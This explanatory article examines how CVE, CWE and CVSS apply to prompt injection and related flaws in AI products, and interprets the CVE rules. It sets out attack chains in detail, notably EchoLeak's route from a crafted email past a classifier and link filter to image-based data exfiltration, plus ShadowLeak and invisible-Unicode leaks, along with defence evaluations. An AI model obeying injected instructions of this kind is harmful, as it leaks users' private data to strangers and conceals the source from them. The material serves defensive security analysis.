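# Why CVE and CVSS struggle with prompt injection, logic flaws and trust-boundary failures in AI products

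## What are CVE, CWE, CVSS and the NVD, and how does a flaw pass through them?

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware. Each flaw has an identifier, the CVE ID, and a short entry, the CVE Record. Vendors, researchers, governments and security toolmakers use the identifier to make sure they are talking about the same flaw. Three other systems add to it. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that cause vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a set of ratings into a severity score from 0 to 10. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes CVE Records and adds data to some of them.

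These systems were developed around software that customers install and later update. Some security flaws in chat assistants and other products built on language models fit them poorly.

### Who does what

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, has maintained the CVE Program since 1999. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) funds the programme. Organisations that the programme authorises as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) do most of the cataloguing. Each CNA assigns CVE IDs and publishes CVE Records within a stated scope, which for a software company is usually its own products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026), there were 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026 and about 327,000 records by mid-April. In these roles, MITRE and the CNAs name and describe flaws but do not fix them.

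MITRE also maintains CWE. CVSS belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association that publishes the scoring method and leaves others to apply it. A vendor can score a flaw in its own product, as can the NVD or an outside researcher, and their scores can differ.

The Computer Security Division at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) produces the NVD, which began in 1999 under another name. A flaw reaches the NVD after CVE, and NVD staff work from information that is already public. According to the NVD's *General FAQs*, they take no part in disclosing vulnerabilities or deciding whether a CVE is legitimate.

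### One bug, from report to patch

SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a program builds a query by pasting in text from outside, an attacker can send a fragment of SQL where the program expects a name or a number and get the database to execute it. This is called SQL injection. CVE-2024-43468 is a SQL injection flaw in Microsoft Configuration Manager, which administrators use to manage large groups of computers.

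*Microsoft Configuration Manager (ConfigMgr) 2403 Unauthenticated SQL injections* (Elyassa, 2025), a technical account from the security firm Synacktiv, traces the flaw to a service that handles messages from the managed computers. The service required no login and put an identifier from the message into a database query without cleaning it. An attacker could run any query with the database's highest privileges and then run commands on the server. Synacktiv reported the flaw to Microsoft on 5 August 2024.

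Microsoft is a CNA, so the report had already reached the organisation with the first claim to assign an ID. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) call this the right of first refusal. If a flaw is already public, a vendor that declines or stays silent for 72 hours loses that right. A supervising body called a Root must then decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, direct another CNA to assign the ID. If the vendor is not a CNA, MITRE prefers that the vendor request the ID, but will accept a request from the finder if the vendor is unwilling or can't be reached.

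Microsoft reserved the CVE ID on 14 August, according to the copy of the full record at GCVE (2024), a European vulnerability database. It confirmed the flaw to Synacktiv on 22 August. The one ID covers two injection points that Elyassa found in functions that run one after the other.

Microsoft released a hotfix for the flaw on 4 September, withdrew it the next day because it was faulty, and issued a revised version on 18 September. Microsoft's *Management point security update for Configuration Manager 2403* describes the update, KB29166583, as improving the security of connections between a server component and the site database. Administrators could therefore install the fix almost three weeks before Microsoft published the CVE Record on 8 October.

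A CNA should publish the record within 24 hours of making a CVE ID public, and must do so within 72. The record must identify at least one affected product, state the type or cause of the flaw, describe it in prose and link to at least one public reference. It should also give the fixed versions and use a CWE entry for the cause. Microsoft's record is about as spare as these requirements allow. Its whole description, "Microsoft Configuration Manager Remote Code Execution Vulnerability", gives the product and the result of an attack but not the mistake behind it, which appears only in the weakness field as CWE-89 (SQL injection).

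Microsoft scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10. The score combines ratings of how hard the attack is and how much damage it does. For this flaw, they mean that an attacker can reach the server over a network without a login, help from a user or special conditions, and can then read, change or disable everything on it.

The NVD's entry appeared about forty minutes after the record. The NVD describes a fixed routine for enrichment, which means adding to a record after publication. Staff read the references, assign a CWE type, supply a CVSS score if there is none, and list the affected products in Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard machine-readable format that automated tools can compare with an organisation's systems. Since April 2026 they have done this only for a narrower set of records. NVD's *CVE-2024-43468 Detail* (2024) lists Microsoft as the source of both the score and the weakness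 type, so the NVD had little left to add except the product list.

Even for a textbook bug, the sources describe the affected versions differently. Elyassa names releases 2303, 2309 and 2403, while the NVD lists 2403, 2409 and 2503. Microsoft's record uses a build number and marks everything below 5.00.9106 as affected. Only release 2403 is on both lists of releases, so tools that rely on different lists will treat some installations differently.

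Most organisations encounter a CVE through a vulnerability scanner, which inspects the computers on a network and reports known flaws. In Nessus, a widely used scanner, Tenable's *Microsoft Configuration Manager Installed (Windows)* check detects the product and collects version information. The check for this flaw, Tenable's *Microsoft Endpoint Configuration Manager RCE (KB29166583)* (2024), followed on 25 October. It lists the CVE ID, a "critical" rating and the number of the missing update. The customer must then install the update. Rapid7's *Patch Tuesday October 2024* (2024) noted on the day of release that administrators had to do this from inside the Configuration Manager console, following specific steps.

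### Severity and risk

A score of 9.8 rates what the flaw would allow on an affected system, but it is easy to misread as a measure of danger. The score is the same whether a company exposes its management server to the internet, keeps it behind several layers of defence or does not own the product.

In the sixteen months after Microsoft published the record, the likelihood of an attack changed a great deal, but the base score was still 9.8 at the end. Microsoft did not mark the flaw as exploited when it published the record. Synacktiv released the technical details and working attack code on 16 January 2025. On 12 February 2026, CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have used in practice, and set 5 March as the deadline for action.

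CVSS has optional metrics that adjust a score for current conditions or a particular network, and some security tool vendors publish their own priority ratings. Tenable rates this flaw 7.4 on its own scale, alongside its CVSS score of 9.8. But risk also depends on what an organisation runs, what it stores and what already protects it, and a CNA cannot know any of that. The CVE Program leaves that judgement to others, and one of its reasons for publishing a vulnerability is that people outside the vendor need to act on it or assess the risk.

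### What made this work

Configuration Manager is one vendor's product with a defined body of code, and Elyassa could point to the file and functions that contained the mistake. It also has version numbers. Although people disagreed about which versions belonged on the list, Microsoft could use the numbers to separate affected copies from repaired ones, and customers could check them on their own machines.

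The fault was also reproducible. A CNA needs reasonable evidence that a vulnerability exists before it assigns an ID, and this evidence is usually easy to get for a conventional bug. Code that pastes outside text into a query does so every time, so the message that works against one unpatched server should work against another with the same configuration. The vendor can test this directly.

The standard fix for SQL injection, the parameterised query, removes the flaw. The program hands the database the query and the outside text separately. As David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the database engine can then never interpret the text as an instruction. A CNA should assign a CVE ID whether or not a fix is available, but fixes affect how the CVE Program counts vulnerabilities. CNAs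 tell two vulnerabilities apart largely by asking whether each is independently fixable, meaning that a vendor could fix one without fixing the other.

Last, the finder, Microsoft and the customer already agreed that the product was supposed to stop strangers from running commands on a customer's management server. The programme's definition of a vulnerability depends on the violation of a security policy, which can be explicit or implicit, so Microsoft did not need to find this rule in a document.

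### The parts of an AI application

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how likely each possible next token is. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This surrounding software is the AI application, which consists of the prompts, data sources, tools, permissions and display that turn the model into a product. The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the application normally places before anything the user types. An agent is an AI application in which the model's output also triggers actions. For example, the model might output a request to search a mailbox or run code. The application carries out the request and feeds the result back to the model, and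 the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

Suppose someone asks an email assistant to summarise the day's messages. The application joins the system prompt, the user's request and the text of the messages into a single sequence and passes it to the model. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains that the developer's instructions and the user's input are both strings of ordinary language, so the model cannot tell them apart by data type. The emails are also ordinary language, so the model cannot use data type to distinguish them from instructions either.

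Developers try to distinguish commands from other text by putting markers around each part of the sequence and training models to give the system prompt more weight than text from elsewhere. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the training makes some continuations more likely than others without creating a separate channel for commands. Models process the request and the document together so that a person can ask for almost anything, in any wording, about any document. Database designers could firmly separate a query from the values that go into it because a database accepts a far narrower range of instructions, in a strict grammar.

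David C argues that this difference makes the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Both problems appear to involve a system treating data as an instruction. A database engine can enforce the separation between data and instructions, but a model only predicts the next token. David C concludes that it is "very possible" prompt injection will never have a complete remedy like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection.

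## How do indirect prompt injection, trust-boundary failures, logic flaws and unsafe rendering work?

A model that cannot separate instructions from data does harm mainly when the surrounding software lets a bad instruction reach private data, a tool or the user's screen. Attacks on AI applications therefore tend to pass through several components, where four kinds of mistake recur. Each closely resembles a type of conventional software bug. The four overlap, so one incident can contain all of them.

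### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the person using the model, and indirect when the instructions are in content that the model reads for someone else, such as an email or a web page.

*How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how an indirect prompt injection usually works. A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The application fetches the page and joins its text to the user's request. The page contains a sentence that the attacker wrote as an instruction, and the model acts on it. The attacker can hide the sentence from human readers by setting it in white on a white background. The attack also works through a plain text file or the data that a tool returns, so it needs no special file format.

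David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate uses hidden text to instruct the model to approve their CV for interview. The recruiter sees an ordinary CV and a high score.

The closest conventional bug to indirect prompt injection is command injection. A program builds an operating system command by inserting outside text, such as a file name, and an attacker supplies a "name" that ends the intended command and starts another. The programmer can fix this by passing the file name as a separate argument, which the system never reads as a command. A prompt has no such separate argument, and the outside text has to influence the output, since a summary of a web page would be useless if it took nothing from the page. The developer has to allow some kinds of influence and block others, based on what the words mean.

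An injected instruction can also outlast the conversation in which it arrives. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* describes Morris II, a demonstration worm. An email assistant stored a malicious message in the database it searched for context. The assistant then wrote new emails containing both the malicious prompt and sensitive information.

### Trust-boundary failures

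A trust boundary is the point in a system where data or requests from a less trusted source reach a more trusted component. The trusted component should check what the source is allowed to request, and a trust-boundary failure occurs when that check is missing or wrong. AI applications have many trust boundaries. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) modelled a healthcare assistant and identified eight security boundaries across its components, which included a web application, patient records, outside tools and the model.

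Suppose an AI office assistant can send email from its user's account. A stranger sends the user a message containing instructions for the assistant to forward a link to the whole department. The assistant reads the message and sends the mail server a request to forward the link. The server checks the assistant's authority, which is the same as the user's, and accepts the request. The link leads to a phishing site, but the email comes from a real colleague's account and, as Microsoft points out, passes the standard checks for forged senders.

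Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. The conventional remedy is to track who made the original request and check that person's rights. This is hard when the request comes from a language model, because the model has read the user's words and the stranger's words together, and its output doesn't reliably show whose words led to the request. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

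Vendors can still move the trust boundary. In a case called GeminiJack, malicious instructions in Google Docs or calendar entries caused a company's search assistant to send data to an outside server. According to Help Net Security, Google responded by separating its Vertex AI Search and Gemini Enterprise products.

### Logic flaws

In a logic flaw, every component works as built, but a permitted sequence of actions defeats the intended security policy. The equivalent in conventional software is a business-logic error. For example, an online shop gives a discount on orders over £100, and a customer claims the discount, removes most of the items and keeps the lower price on the rest. The discount code and the basket both work correctly, but the developers failed to rule out that order of events.

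Help Net Security describes a similar demonstration against the coding assistant Antigravity. As part of its job, the assistant read a documentation page that contained hidden instructions. It then collected pieces of the user's code and details of an access key for Amazon's cloud service, which it could also read. It sent them to an outside service that was on its default list of approved destinations.

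A programmer who inspected the page reader, the file reader and the approved list separately might find nothing wrong. The fix is a new rule about using them together, such as requiring the assistant to ask before sending anything once it has read an outside page. This rule also interrupts legitimate work, because developers often want an assistant to read documentation and then contact an online service.

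### Unsafe rendering

Unsafe rendering means displaying model output in a way that lets it load remote content, run code or hide text from the user. Many chat interfaces convert the model's answer from Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, to HTML, which the browser handles like any other web page.

Cross-site scripting is a related flaw in conventional web software. If a website copies a visitor's comment into a page without encoding it, and the comment contains a script, the next visitor's browser runs the script as if the site had written it. Web developers guard against this by encoding the comment, so the browser shows it as plain text. They can also set a Content Security Policy (CSP), which limits where the page can load images, scripts and other material from.

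A remote image can leak data without running any script. The browser has to request the image from a web address, and that address can contain extra text. The attacker injects an instruction for the model to include an image from the attacker's server and to put private information in the image's address. The browser requests the image as soon as the answer appears, and the attacker reads the information in the server's log. A link can leak data in the same way, but the user has to click it.

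Active content is the closest match to cross-site scripting. Suppose a user asks for an interactive chart and the model returns a small web page containing a script. If the interface inserts this page directly into its own, the script may be able to read the rest of the conversation or act as the user. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) recommends a content security policy (CSP) that prevents model output from running scripts, submitting forms or opening frames, together with a filter that reduces the output to a safe subset of HTML.

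Some Unicode characters are invisible to people, but a model can still read and write them. Attackers can use them to hide instructions in a document that looks harmless, or to take data out through a link that looks ordinary. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and place what it found, invisibly, in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Invisible text also weakens any safeguard that depends on a person approving an action, because the person cannot see everything they are approving.

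Vendors can fix unsafe rendering in ordinary code, whatever the model writes. Amazon stopped displaying links in its Amazon Q for Business assistant. Google's Gemini does not display images from external addresses, according to a Google statement quoted by the security firm Checkmarx. These fixes work only if they cover every way of writing a link or image and every server the browser may contact.

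### EchoLeak, from email to outgoing request

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching material they can already open, including their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. It adds the most relevant results to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could use this process to steal data with a single email, an attack they named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

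In the record for the flaw (CVE-2025-32711), which GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft calls it "command injection" and gives information disclosure as the result. Microsoft scored it 9.3 and the NVD 7.5.

The attacker needs no account at the victim's company and never communicates with Copilot directly. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions that appear to address the employee. Microsoft had a classifier to stop such text before it reached the model, and a filter to remove external links from Copilot's answers. The researchers got past both by writing the email and the link in forms that neither recognised.

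The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot then searches for relevant material, and the researchers wrote the email to match many likely questions. If the search selects the email, Copilot puts the outsider's text in the same prompt as the company's internal documents. EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the employee does not have to open the email or click anything, although they do have to use Copilot.

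The model then follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and puts it in the address of an image in its answer. It also follows an instruction not to mention the email as a source, so the employee can't tell from the answer where the image came from. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", because untrusted text has directed the model to trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to an old Unix problem in which a user with few rights gets a program with more rights to open a protected file.

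When Copilot displays the answer, the browser tries to load the image. The page's CSP blocks the attacker's server, but it allows several Microsoft domains, including those for Teams. The researchers found a Teams service that would fetch any address given to it. The browser therefore contacts Teams, which sends the attacker's server a request containing the stolen information. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint instead of Teams, but the employee had to accept an invitation first.

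| Link in the chain | Kind of flaw | Was there a conventional fix? |
|---|---|---|
| The email's instructions get past the classifier | Indirect prompt injection | No. A better classifier catches more attacks but cannot guarantee to catch them all |
| Copilot puts an outsider's email beside internal documents | Logic flaw | In part. Copilot could leave out external email, at the cost of useful answers |
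| The model uses the employee's access to serve the outsider | Indirect prompt injection and trust-boundary failure | No. The model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is following |
| Copilot displays an image with an external address | Unsafe rendering | Yes. The interface can refuse all such images |
| Teams passes the request to the attacker's server | Trust-boundary failure | Yes. Microsoft can restrict what the service fetches or remove it from the CSP |

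The Teams link would have been a flaw in any web application. Reddy and Gujral classify it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request for them. The retrieval link is harder to assign to a component, because Copilot had permission to read both the email and the documents, and its search worked as designed. Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

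Any one of several fixes could break the chain. Reddy and Gujral list defences in a table, which they call theoretical because they did not reproduce the attack. According to the table, a strict CSP, a list of approved addresses and human approval of external content would each stop the automatic leak, but labelling the untrusted parts of the prompt would not. They are inconsistent about external email. They write that EchoLeak would fail if Copilot never used such email to answer questions about internal projects, but in the table they mark a similar rule as insufficient.

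Microsoft fixed the service on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral, relying on public reports, say that Copilot now strips some links and images from incoming external content and that customers can limit its use of outside communications. These changes close off routes that the attack used, but they don't give the model a way to distinguish an instruction from a quotation.

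More records of information disclosure in Microsoft 365 Copilot have followed. GCVE lists CVE-2025-59252 as command injection, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) attributes a later one to AI command injection. The general type of flaw clearly persisted, but the descriptions are too brief to establish whether either attack reused part of EchoLeak.

Some attacks need no rendering. ShadowLeak, reported to OpenAI in June 2025, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find private data in the inbox and visit a web address containing that data, so blocking images in the chat window would not have stopped the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request left from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring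 software might have recorded nothing.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

David C dates SQL injection to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010. Better defaults and a decade of breaches then made it rare on websites. He doubts that prompt injection will follow the same course, because a model has no built-in separation between instructions and data to enforce. Blocking known phrases is an especially weak defence, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises developers to treat the remaining risk as permanent and limit the damage an injection can do. He argues that if an organisation cannot tolerate that risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

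Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, find the comparison more useful. They put prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows, in which data written past the end of its allotted memory can take control of a program. Engineers brought the older bugs under control by changing the structure of the software, not by detecting malicious input better. Narisetty and colleagues agree with David C that nobody can make this change inside the model, and conclude that the separation has to go outside it, in code that decides which actions the model may take.

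The two positions are compatible, but a parameterised query prevents SQL injection, whereas a control outside the model only blocks some of the actions that follow a successful prompt injection. An injected model can still do anything the control permits. A read-only database account similarly limits the damage from SQL injection without removing the bug.

### Can the model learn to refuse?

Training has made models harder to attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

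These rates do not translate directly into the chance of a real attack. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which made their task easier than a real attacker's, but they usually also had to keep the attack out of the model's final answer, which made it harder. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the models did not become harder to break as the competition went on. The results are for models from late 2025. Gray Swan has repeated the competition through August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

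An attack with a low success rate per attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent against an automated attacker. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, the success rate after a hundred would be about 99%. The lower measured rate suggests that some targets consistently resisted the attack.

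Defences that rely on detecting attacks have done badly against attackers who can adapt. Narisetty and colleagues describe an experiment on twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. When the experimenters tailored attacks to each defence, they beat most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result, using an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that depended on the model protecting itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's own code, which checked each response before the user received it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the experimenters had planted the secrets, which made them much easier to check for than the sensitive parts of a company's mailboxes.

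### Limiting what an injected model can do

David C passes on the design rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, Copilot would have lost access to internal documents as soon as it read the outsider's email, so the EchoLeak attack could not have stolen data from them. But Copilot also could not have answered a question that needed both the email and the documents.

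FIDES, a Microsoft design, refines this idea by labeling data with how much the system trusts it and who may see it. The labels stay with the data as the agent works, and ordinary code checks them before any consequential action. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks. Attacks succeeded again when the policy checks were switched off, which shows that the protection came from the checks and that the model itself was still vulnerable to injection.

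CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into a fixed program, so text that arrives later cannot add steps, and it controls how data moves through that program. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kinds it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL's developers showed that information could still leak through side channels, which are indirect signals such as whether the agent takes a particular step.

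Progent applies written rules to each tool the agent tries to use. Its developers reported that it cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written to get around Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues describe this as a single data point from a weak model and one type of attack, and warn that other researchers have yet to test most of these designs against attackers who adapt.

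Results also depend on how faithfully a developer builds the control and what it covers. *INFUSE* (2026) tested simplified versions of CaMeL and Progent that checked an agent's commands. Across five models, neither version produced a statistically significant reduction in attacks. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations, so it is limited evidence about the full designs, but it is a reason not to assume that every check outside the model will work.

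The larger obstacle may be that defences make agents less useful. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. A defence can look good on the other 91 by holding the agent to its original plan. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in which the agent has to replan and to follow helpful instructions from outside sources. Almost all of the ten defences they tested either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL and Progent both lost much of their usefulness, CaMeL because it depends on the initial plan and Progent because accurate rules are hard to write for a large set of tools. An agent that ignores all outside instructions cannot, for example, finish a purchase when the checkout page tells it to log in first.

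## Does a prompt injection count as a vulnerability under the CVE rules?

A prompt injection can count as a vulnerability only if it leads to a security failure, such as private data reaching someone who should not have it. The CVE Program's *Operational Rules* have no section on prompt injection, so CNAs have to apply general rules to reports of it. The current version, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026 and mentions AI only in a rule about types of technology.

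In the CVE rules, "must" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. Most of the rules for deciding whether something is a vulnerability are "should" rules, so a CNA can depart from them without breaking a requirement. New versions of the rules do not apply retroactively, so the changes in 4.2.0 are no reason to withdraw the records for EchoLeak and other earlier flaws.

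### The definition

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first covers weaknesses in a product that an attacker can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Confidentiality means only the right people can read something, integrity means only the right people can change it, and availability means it works when they need it. A security policy defines who those people are and what they may do.

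The definition has no "and" or "or" between its two parts, so it is unclear whether a flaw has to satisfy both. Rule 4.1.2 supports the looser reading, that either part is enough. Under this rule, a CNA should not treat something as a vulnerability if it has no security impact, and "another violation of security policy" is listed as an example of impact, alongside more access for an attacker and less availability. The difference rarely matters for a data leak, which usually satisfies both parts.

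People also disagree about what counts as a weakness. A model that follows an injected instruction is continuing text, as its developer trained it to do, so a vendor could argue that nothing in it is broken. NVIDIA reasons this way about attacks that copy a model by sending it many queries. It considers the model to be working normally and places the weakness in the surrounding application's access controls and output handling. By the same reasoning, a product open to prompt injection would still have a vulnerability, but in the application rather than the model.

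"It works as designed" is also a weak defence under CWE. CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* (April 2026) explains that CWE describes most weaknesses as insecure behaviour, which can come from the design, the code, the configuration or, in machine learning, the data. The page adds that common attacks on AI are still difficult to separate from the weaknesses that make them possible. Because "prompt injection" is the name of an attack and a CVE ID identifies a vulnerability, a CNA has to ask what the product allowed the injected text to do.

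### Getting past a filter

Many vendors use a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reach the model, and a researcher may report only that some text gets past it. Rule 4.1.6 covers such reports. Under the wording the CVE Program adopted in version 4.2.0, getting around "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not normally count as a vulnerability. Exceptions include cases where the technique is "fundamentally ineffective" or where there is a specific vulnerability in its implementation.

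In version 4.0, from 2024, a bypass could fall under the exception if the vendor explicitly claimed that the product detected a specific pattern and it failed to do so. Suppose a vendor advertises that its filter catches instructions in white text on a white background, and a researcher shows that it misses them. Under that wording, the researcher could point to the advertisement. The current rule no longer mentions vendor claims, so the researcher has a stronger case with evidence about the technique or the code. The exceptions it lists are only examples, though, so a CNA could still accept a broken claim as grounds for an ID.

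The CVE rules set no success rate that separates a fundamentally ineffective injection filter from an inherently imperfect one, so it is hard to tell which label applies. Most of the published defences that Narisetty and colleagues describe failed against attackers who adapted to them. One CNA could reasonably call such a filter fundamentally ineffective, while another could call it inherently imperfect because it still stops attackers who make no special effort.

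A bug in the implementation is easier to recognise. In EchoLeak, the classifier failed to detect the instructions in the email, which is an ordinary error for an imperfect detector. The link filter, however, missed a link that the chat interface could display. Programmers can list the ways of writing a link in Markdown and test the filter on each, so this second failure looks much more like a bug in the code.

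Rule 4.1.6 applies only to the bypass, not to what the attacker does next. If someone disguises malware to get it past antivirus software and then exploits a bug in the operating system, that bug is still a vulnerability.

### Technology, changed expectations and doubt

Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CNA from deciding whether to assign an ID based solely on the type of technology, and it lists AI and machine learning among its examples. The prohibition was already in version 4.0. A vendor therefore can't reject a report just because "language models do that", nor can a researcher claim an ID just because the product contains a language model. Because the rule covers only decisions based solely on the technology, a vendor can still argue that the report shows no security impact, or that the attacker only got past an imperfect filter.

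Under Rule 4.1.13, CNAs may decide that something has become a vulnerability because conditions outside the product have changed, even if the software has not. Examples include a cryptographic algorithm that faster computers have made insecure and a protocol that sends data unencrypted, which people used to accept.

Some AI flaws fit this description. For example, a chat interface that loads images from any web address may have seemed convenient and harmless until researchers showed that a prompt-injected model could use the images to send data out. Under 4.1.13, a CNA may call that behaviour a vulnerability even if the vendor never changed it. But the rule is optional, so another CNA can decline to assign an ID for the same behaviour and still comply.

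If a CNA has made a reasonable effort in good faith and still can't reach a clear decision, rule 4.4.3 recommends assigning an ID so that people can identify and discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus about such issues develops, the CVE Program must consider updating its rules.

This is a sensible default for a new kind of flaw, because an unnecessary record can later be marked as rejected, while a flaw without an ID is hard to discuss. However, the rule only helps if the CNA is in doubt, so a vendor that is certain prompt injection is a model quality problem will never apply it. Consulting others might introduce some doubt, and the rules recommend that CNAs do so before making an unusual judgement, but they do not require it.

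### Three cases

The answers in this table are an interpretation of version 4.2.0, not rulings by the CVE Program. A CNA could defend a different answer for some variants of each case.

| Case | Likely answer | Main reason | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak produces only offensive text | Not a vulnerability | No security impact (4.1.2) | The text alters something that belongs to another person |
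| An injection makes an assistant send private mail to a stranger | Vulnerability | Loss of confidentiality (the definition) | The user knowingly turned off a documented safeguard |
| Text gets past an injection filter and has no further effect | Not a vulnerability | No security impact (4.1.2) and an imperfect detector (4.1.6) | The filter is itself the security product, or its code has a bug with a security impact |

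A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce material its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a user persuades a chatbot to write a page of insults that nobody else sees. A CNA should not treat this as a vulnerability, because the user has not gained access to anyone's data, changed anything that belongs to someone else, or stopped the service.

A jailbreak that violates a vendor's policy against offensive text probably doesn't count as a vulnerability on that basis. The definition requires a *security* policy, and the CVE Program describes its subject as technical, cybersecurity vulnerabilities. A rule about what a chatbot may write to its user is more naturally a content policy. Similarly, OpenAI's CVE policy (2025) covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data.

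More dangerous output does not necessarily make a jailbreak a vulnerability. Usable instructions for building a weapon could do far more harm than a leaked calendar entry, but the leak is a loss of confidentiality, while the instructions may not affect the security of any system. The CVE Program recommends disclosing vulnerabilities that could cause significant harm, but the CNA must first determine that a vulnerability exists. The program also holds that any public disclosure that meets its criteria should receive an ID, whatever the severity. A CNA could therefore be right to assign an ID to the calendar leak and refuse one for the weapon instructions, although the vendor would still have good reason to fix the jailbreak.

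The answer changes if the text reaches someone else's work. If a stranger's web page makes an assistant add insults to a report the user is writing, the attacker has altered another person's document, which is a loss of integrity.

In the mail case, a stranger's email contains hidden instructions. The assistant reads them while summarising the inbox and sends one of the user's private messages to the stranger. The stranger gains information they could not reach before, which satisfies both 4.1.2 and the first part of the definition. The leak also violates an implicit security policy, because strangers may not read a customer's mail even if the vendor never wrote that down.

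Even if the vendor calls this a filter bypass, rule 4.1.6 does not extend to the leak that follows. Under 4.2.3, the fact that every language model is open to prompt injection cannot be the only reason to refuse a CVE ID. CNAs should also assign IDs whether or not a fix exists, so the lack of a complete fix does not help the vendor.

A more serious objection is that a CNA needs reasonable evidence that the vulnerability exists, and an injection that worked once may fail the next ten times. The rules set no minimum success rate and leave the CNA to judge whether the evidence is enough. A low success rate is no reason to dismiss a report, since an attacker can keep trying, but a screenshot of one success without instructions for repeating it is weak evidence.

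CNAs have already published records for flaws like this one, including EchoLeak. GCVE's *CWE 1427* lists another, CVE-2024-3303, in the software development platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a bug or task ticket that only certain people may read. The violation was easy to recognise because GitLab's access rules had made the issue private before the AI feature processed it.

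The filter case is different because nothing happens after the bypass. The model may ignore the instruction, or it may have no tools or private data to misuse. Even if a CNA accepts that the filter is fundamentally ineffective, which satisfies an exception in 4.1.6, the researcher still has to show a security impact under 4.1.2. The bypass may be a useful warning, since the vendor might later connect the assistant to a mailbox, but CVE records describe flaws that already exist.

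The case is harder if the filter is a separate product whose only job is to block injected instructions. Customers depend on it for security, so a CNA could reasonably treat a serious failure as a violation of the product's implicit policy. But a CNA could also reasonably exclude the failure under 4.1.6, because antivirus software has one main job too, and its failure to recognise a new virus is the sort of imperfection that the rule excludes.

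### The missing security policy

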